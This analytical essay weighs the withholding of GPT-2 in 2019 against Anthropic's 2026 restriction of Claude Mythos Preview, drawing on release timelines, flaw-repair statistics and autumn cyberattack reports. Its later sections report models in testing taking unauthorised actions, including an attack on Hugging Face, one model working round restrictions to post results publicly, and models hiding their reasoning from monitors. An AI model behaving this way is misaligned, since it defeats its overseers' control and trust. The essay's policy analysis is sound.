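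Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that restricting access to models affects who holds power as well as what research is possible. People need a model's parameters to retrain it or study its inner workings, and a chat service doesn't provide them. Howard feared that if only a few companies had full access, they could become more powerful than governments. He also quoted researchers at Stanford and Princeton who warned that security flaws in closed models might go unnoticed until they caused harm.

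Howard argued mainly against proposals to license AI developers, and his objection applies more to permanently closed models than to delayed ones. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public at once but kept its weights private. Outsiders had to wait nine months for the full GPT-2, but they then got all of its weights. Critics who object to lost research access therefore have a stronger case against API-only access than against delay. Releasing the weights would restore that access, but with image models, that kind of release led to the abuse images.

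### Lessons from real use

OpenAI argued in its 2025 account of its safety approach that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If AI improves gradually, the current model is a good guide to the next one, and a developer can learn from how people use and misuse it. Society also gets time to adapt while the models are still fairly weak. A lab that keeps its models to itself misses these lessons, and may discover a problem only when a later, more capable model makes it worse.

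OpenAI did learn from how people used its models. It saw people make medical spam with GPT-3, and it drew on user requests in training GPT-4. But it learned much of this while access to GPT-3 was still limited, so a lab can learn from real use without opening its model to everyone.

A limited trial is less useful for detecting rare harms. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in every 100,000. A trial with 1,000 people has only about a 1% chance of including such a case, while a service with a million users would have about ten. A wide release can reveal a danger that a small trial would miss, but only after people have been harmed.

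The main objection to iterative deployment is that the public bears the risk of the developer's test. Users at least choose to try the product, though few think of themselves as test subjects. The risk also falls on people who made no such choice, such as the women whose photographs users altered with Grok.

Dario Amodei has recognised this difference. In his 2024 interview with Perrigo, he said that Anthropic mostly ran like a normal business, but that its legal structure let it "do the right thing" when its actions affected people who had not consented to them. Perrigo pointed out that a small, unaccountable group still held power at the company, and that it was unclear whether the public could sue the board for neglecting safety.

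Howard had raised a similar worry in 2019. In computer security, a "zero-day" attack exploits a flaw before anyone can prepare, and he was not sure he wanted AI developers to treat such surprises as normal. A developer can partly address this worry by warning people before a release, starting with volunteers, and listening to their complaints.

OpenAI also accepts that iterative deployment has limits. It describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and says the risks of a future model could outweigh its benefits. In that case, it might limit access or release only tools the model had developed.

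### The race between labs

Perrigo wrote that holding Claude back in 2022 probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but he didn't explain how he got the figure. A Google founder also thought his company had lost ground. Anthropic recovered well. Its Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable public model when it came out in March 2024, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company had confidentially filed to sell shares on the stock market. Either way, money that moves from one AI company to another is not a loss to the public unless the company that gains is less careful.

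The public benefit of Anthropic's restraint has an upper limit. If ChatGPT started the race, holding Claude back delayed it by at most the time between Claude being ready and ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. That was about three months by Perrigo's dates, or six to eight by Anthropic's own. Amodei's estimate that the world gained "a few months" fits within these limits, but it assumes that rivals would have reacted to a chatbot from a company of about 50 people as strongly as they did to ChatGPT.

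Other labs certainly reacted to ChatGPT. Google, which had kept LaMDA mostly closed since 2021, announced Bard about ten weeks later, and Anthropic deployed Claude once public models had narrowed the gap. Microsoft is a less convincing example, because it was already testing a chatbot in India before ChatGPT's launch. We can observe that Google and Anthropic changed their timing, but we can only infer whether the faster race made AI more dangerous.

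Their restraint gave OpenAI the lead, but OpenAI showed some caution too, spending months on safety work for GPT-4. Still, it released the model even though its forecasters thought waiting longer would slow the race, so it seems to have put less weight than Anthropic on slowing competitors.

Amodei has since argued that a lab can do more good by competing than by staying out. He calls this a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts safety rules and its rivals feel pressure to follow. Anthropic promised not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safeguards, and by 2024 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies. This is some evidence that a leading lab can influence the others, and a lab that withholds its models and falls behind may lose that influence. But the promises are voluntary, and Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace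 Institute, a research organisation, told Perrigo that they "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". Other critics said Anthropic's powerful models added to the pressure on everyone else.

EFF feared in 2019 that withholding a model would instead encourage a race. If OpenAI made secrecy respectable, other companies might publish less and compete more, and research would resemble "an arms race between corporate giants". By July 2023, according to Howard, the best openly available language models were not as good as GPT-4 or Claude, whose makers kept the parameters private. That fits EFF's prediction, but companies that expected to earn billions from their models had enough reason to keep them private without GPT-2's example. Jack Clark suspected that the delay led more people to copy GPT-2, which is another way secrecy could speed up AI development.

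### Belief in later warnings

Katja Grace has argued that most sensible warnings turn out to be false alarms, but people may still stop listening to warnings. A lab that warned about a harmless model in 2019 could therefore have made people less likely to heed anyone's later warning about a dangerous one.

No survey or experiment appears to measure whether the GPT-2 warning made people take later ones less seriously. Researchers could test this by telling half the participants about the 2019 warning, then asking everyone how seriously they take a new one. Pew Research Center's March 2023 survey offers only indirect evidence. It found that 42% of American adults had heard nothing at all about ChatGPT, which had been in the news for months. Far fewer people can have remembered OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 than had heard of ChatGPT, so the warning probably did little to change how the general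 public saw later ones. Any loss of trust is more likely among people who follow AI closely, such as researchers, journalists and officials. They are a small group, but their opinion affects which warnings lead to action.

People used the GPT-2 story against Anthropic in 2026. When the company limited access to Claude Mythos Preview that April, The Decoder wrote that the industry had "rolled its eyes" at OpenAI in 2019, but that Anthropic had real evidence this time. In June, after Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, the AI critic Gary Marcus described the episode as a familiar routine in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* and asked, "Anyone remember 2019?"

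These anecdotes show that GPT-2 gives sceptics a convenient example, but Marcus might have been just as sceptical without it. Retellings have also exaggerated the example. The Decoder repeated the headlines of 2019 when it wrote that OpenAI itself had declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release".

Withholding a model can also add to a lab's credibility. Perrigo reported that delaying Claude did this for Anthropic. This example is no more systematic than the evidence on the other side, but it suggests that people may judge a warning partly by what the person giving it has sacrificed.

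### Caution or marketing

Some critics think the warnings were never sincere. Howard reported in 2019 that many language researchers saw no reason for OpenAI to keep GPT-2 to itself except to generate "media hype". *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision’* (Small, 2026) reported in April that critics were calling Anthropic's restrictions on its Mythos model a marketing ploy. Marcus wrote in June that Anthropic had "played the media like a fiddle", then added some safeguards and released the model.

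A company can sincerely fear misuse and still enjoy the publicity, so no single fact will settle its motives, but whether it announced its decision is a useful clue. Anthropic did not publicly announce Claude when it decided to hold it back in 2022, so the decision could not have worked as advertising at the time, even if the company used the story later. OpenAI did publicise GPT-2, and the early access it gave journalists supports the charge of marketing. However, it had no GPT-2 product to sell, and it eventually gave the full model away.

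Another clue is whether outsiders can check the danger. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport pointed out that Anthropic had already reported finding more than 500 serious software flaws with an earlier model, Opus 4.6. Mythos scored 83.1% on a cybersecurity test, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, but Newport thought it was hard to tell how much better Mythos really was while Anthropic kept it private. Companies can at least confirm the flaws in their own software, whereas nobody could have confirmed OpenAI's list of possible abuses that way in 2019.

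How a delay ends may be better evidence of its purpose than how it begins. According to Fortune, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public just over a week after its stock market filing, and a critic could reasonably suspect a connection. But Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, which a company interested purely in sales would have had less reason to do. In October, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reported Amodei's defence that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. Only about two months passed between the official announcement in April and the release of Fable 5, so he was presumably counting from an earlier date.

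Turning away customers is better evidence of caution than issuing a warning, because it costs the company money. An independent test of the model before and after the delay would be even better, provided it used requests the company had named in advance as its reason for waiting. If the released version still carried out those requests, the delay would have achieved little beyond publicity, even if the company had meant well.

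## Whether the record of early models predicts later ones

People who think the labs of 2022 worried too much often argue that earlier warnings about AI models mostly did not come true, so current ones will not either. This argument uses a reference class, a group of similar past cases from which a forecaster estimates what will happen next. Insurers reason this way when they base a new driver's premium on how often drivers of the same age have crashed.

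The record of earlier AI models is a good guide to a new one if the new model has much the same capabilities, safeguards and users. It was a good guide for the full GPT-2, which OpenAI released in November 2019. The Brown University group's copy had been public for about two months and had caused little trouble. It had similar abilities, no safeguards and much the same users, so it was reasonable to expect OpenAI's version to cause as little trouble.

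The record of early models is a weaker guide to later ones when the means of access, the users or the capabilities change. OpenAI could monitor people who used GPT-3, so GPT-3's record is a poor guide to models that people run on their own computers. GPT-2 mostly attracted people who could program, while anyone could use ChatGPT. A change in capabilities matters most, because if a model can do something no earlier model could, there is no record of how people use that ability. For example, nobody can predict from years of harmless text generators what will happen when the public gets a program that breaks into computers.

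The answer also depends on which earlier technologies a new model is compared with. A model that is good at finding security flaws can be grouped with earlier language models, whose makers' warnings were mostly followed by little harm, or with security-testing software, which criminals have also used.

### Too early or too late

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it is dangerous to wait for visible effects before acting on a technology that is improving exponentially. "We will inevitably respond too late," Mowshowitz argues.

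Suppose, using invented numbers, that the harm people can do with the newest models doubles every six months, and that a defence takes 18 months to build. If work starts when somebody first notices the harm, the harm will have grown eightfold by the time the defence is ready. If work starts a year earlier, the harm will only have doubled, but people will have spent that year preparing for a harm nobody could yet see.

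Critics can reply that the same reasoning applies to every model from GPT-2 to the newest, so no one can use it to identify the dangerous one.

That is a good reply to anyone who wants to delay every model, but Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for current models, with proper precautions, as long as developers use it partly to work out when to stop. He also thinks a developer can be much bolder with a model it keeps on its own servers, because it has better options if something goes wrong.

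Mowshowitz sees GPT-2 as an example of this approach, in which OpenAI tested whether the model was harmful while the company could still turn it off. That overstates OpenAI's control, since it could not recall the versions it had already published.

Both sides therefore need a way to recognise when a new model is dangerous. The record of earlier models can't show this, so the evidence has to come from testing the new model.

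### Claude Mythos Preview beside GPT-2

Claude Mythos Preview is a good test case because Anthropic had evidence of that kind. *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that Anthropic would give the model only to organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | Claude Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Sample texts and a list of possible abuses | Thousands of serious software flaws, with details of some already repaired |
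| Who had access at first | The public (smallest version only) | 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| Condition for wider release | None, only a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months | Safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs |
| Wait for a public version | Nine months, for the full model | Nine weeks, for a similar model with safeguards |

The evidence for Mythos Preview was much stronger. One flaw the model found had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the flaw's details. Once Anthropic reveals those details, anyone can use the hash to check that it had them in April.

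Mythos Preview also far outperformed the model before it, Claude Opus 4.6, in a test using known flaws in a web browser. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.6 produced only two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Opus 4.6's record was therefore little help in predicting what people might do with its successor.

These results came from Anthropic, but some outsiders found them believable. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the developer Simon Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, called the risks credible and the extra time for defenders "a reasonable trade-off". Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said that AI-written security reports had suddenly stopped being mostly junk. He was describing AI tools in general, so his account supports Anthropic's claim about the trend more than its claim that Mythos Preview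 stood out.

Anthropic's condition for wider release was clearer than anything OpenAI offered in 2019, but Anthropic did not say how good the safeguards had to be. On 2 June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that Anthropic had not yet built the necessary safeguards and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, describing its safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". Anthropic may have finished its tests that week, or the earlier statement may have been out of date. Outsiders can't tell, because Anthropic had not named a score the safeguards had to reach.

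Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5 for risk. They pass a request to a weaker model if it concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or seems to be an attempt to copy Fable 5's abilities. Vetted security teams got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the restrictions on hacking. The public therefore still did not have access to the capability that had worried Anthropic in April.

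Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method of bypassing the safeguards on almost any request, without finding one. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the US government placed export controls on the model in mid-June, citing security concerns, and that Anthropic restored access about two weeks later.

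### What the head start achieved

The delay was meant to give defenders time to repair software before attackers had similar tools. In June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. By that month its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and by October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

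Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, and repairs have been slow. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports what Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, found when he examined Anthropic's public list of flaws as it stood on 2 November.

| Flaws on the public list | Number |
|---|---|
| Repaired | 217 |
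| Reported to the people who maintain the software, but not marked as repaired | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to them | 193 |
| Total, without duplicates and withdrawn reports | 5,276 |

Only about 4% of the flaws were marked as repaired. The number of repaired flaws had risen by 15 since early September, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). At that pace, repairing the 4,866 flaws that maintainers already know about would take almost 50 years. But Anthropic updates the list in infrequent batches, so the real pace may be faster.

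The list also leaves out much of the project. It covers only open-source software, as Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Glasswing*. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly repair flaws in their own products, and those repairs don't appear on the list. The 217 repairs are therefore a minimum, and nobody outside the project knows the true total.

Some of the reports were also wrong or trivial. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 described no security flaw and six described minor ones. Anthropic had begun sending unverified reports to maintainers who asked for them, because its staff couldn't check everything. The project had promised to help volunteers, but this moved much of the checking to them.

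Garrity wondered whether the launch had been "an overhyped marketing campaign". He found 442 publicly catalogued flaws that he could credit to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026, and attackers had exploited only two of them. He took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated.

The low number of repairs is a fair criticism of what the delay achieved, but the count of two exploited flaws is weak evidence about the danger. Anthropic was telling maintainers about flaws so they could repair them before attackers found them. If that works, few of those flaws will ever be exploited. The count also doesn't measure what criminals would have done with Mythos Preview, because they never had it.

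### The attacks of autumn 2026

For several months after the announcement, a sceptic could say that the predicted wave of attacks had not come. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that in early November, officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had still not seen a rise in exploited flaws to match the surge in discovered ones.

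On 24 November the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two November statements are compatible, because attackers can break into more organisations without using newly discovered flaws, for example by finding a password or access key that somebody forgot to remove. But the rise began around the time people were noting that there had been none, which shows how quickly an argument based on the lack of a rise so far can go out of date.

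In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) quoted the NCSC as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those the agency had seen. They were also easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that this might not last.

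None of this can be traced to a particular released frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The NCSC blamed security-testing programs that direct an AI model through an attack. Attackers combined these programs with cheap open models or with commercial models, to which they bought access from illegal resellers. Some resellers may have sold access to the best public models, but the NCSC named no developer.

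This is useful evidence for critics of delay that withholding the best model does little to stop people who can manage with a less capable one. But it is poor evidence that the best models are safe to release, since the attackers did so much with weaker tools and known vulnerabilities. In December, NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models had changed the risk for every organisation.

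OpenAI had reached a similar view of its own model, Astra, and like Anthropic was deciding which abilities to release and to whom. In August it slowed the release because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. In September it said that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold, and that the company would release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

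### Trouble before release

Some of the clearest incidents of 2026 involved models that the public could not use, so a record that counts only what happened after a release will miss them. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. According to Fortune (2026), models under internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

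OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model designed to work alone on hard problems for very long periods got past the company's tests. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but the task instructions said to post them on a public site. The model spent an hour finding a way round the restrictions and then posted the results publicly.

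OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour, which staff noticed only during limited internal use. The company paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can stop it. The monitor was needed because steps that each look harmless can together break a rule.

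OpenAI checked the changes by rerunning a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones minor. It then restored limited access. In July, it reported no serious failures since then, but that record covers only several weeks and comes from the company that built both the model and the tests.

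OpenAI concluded that the episode showed the value of iterative deployment. But the users were a small group inside the company, and OpenAI could stop them at once, so the episode was closer to the controlled deployment Mowshowitz recommends than to a public launch. It also weakens the argument for replacing the record of earlier models with tests, because these tests had been designed around how those earlier models behaved.

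### The argument inside the labs

By the autumn, some of the strongest warnings came from the labs' own staff. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added in the post, which Axios quoted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly agreed with him.

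The dispute then turned to models that nobody outside the labs had seen. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the debate. They said researchers had no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models, and that some models hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it to the people monitoring them.

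Her sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem could be solved. Others wanted the companies to keep future models internal and sell only products built with them, or to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

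The sources were anonymous, and their fears don't show how great the danger is. A critic could fairly respond to Coxon's deadline by citing Jack Clark's lesson from GPT-2, that experts are bad at predicting when harm will come. That lesson applies less well to the employees' complaints about control, because the employees were partly describing behaviour that researchers had already seen. In 2019, by contrast, OpenAI's staff were mostly worried about what other people might do later.

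Keeping models inside a company would not remove this risk. Anthropic was already using an unreleased model, which it called Model 2, heavily for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," the company's spokesperson said. Withholding GPT-2 kept it from the spammers and propagandists OpenAI was worried about. Withholding a model offers much less protection if it can break into another company's computers while its developer is still testing it.
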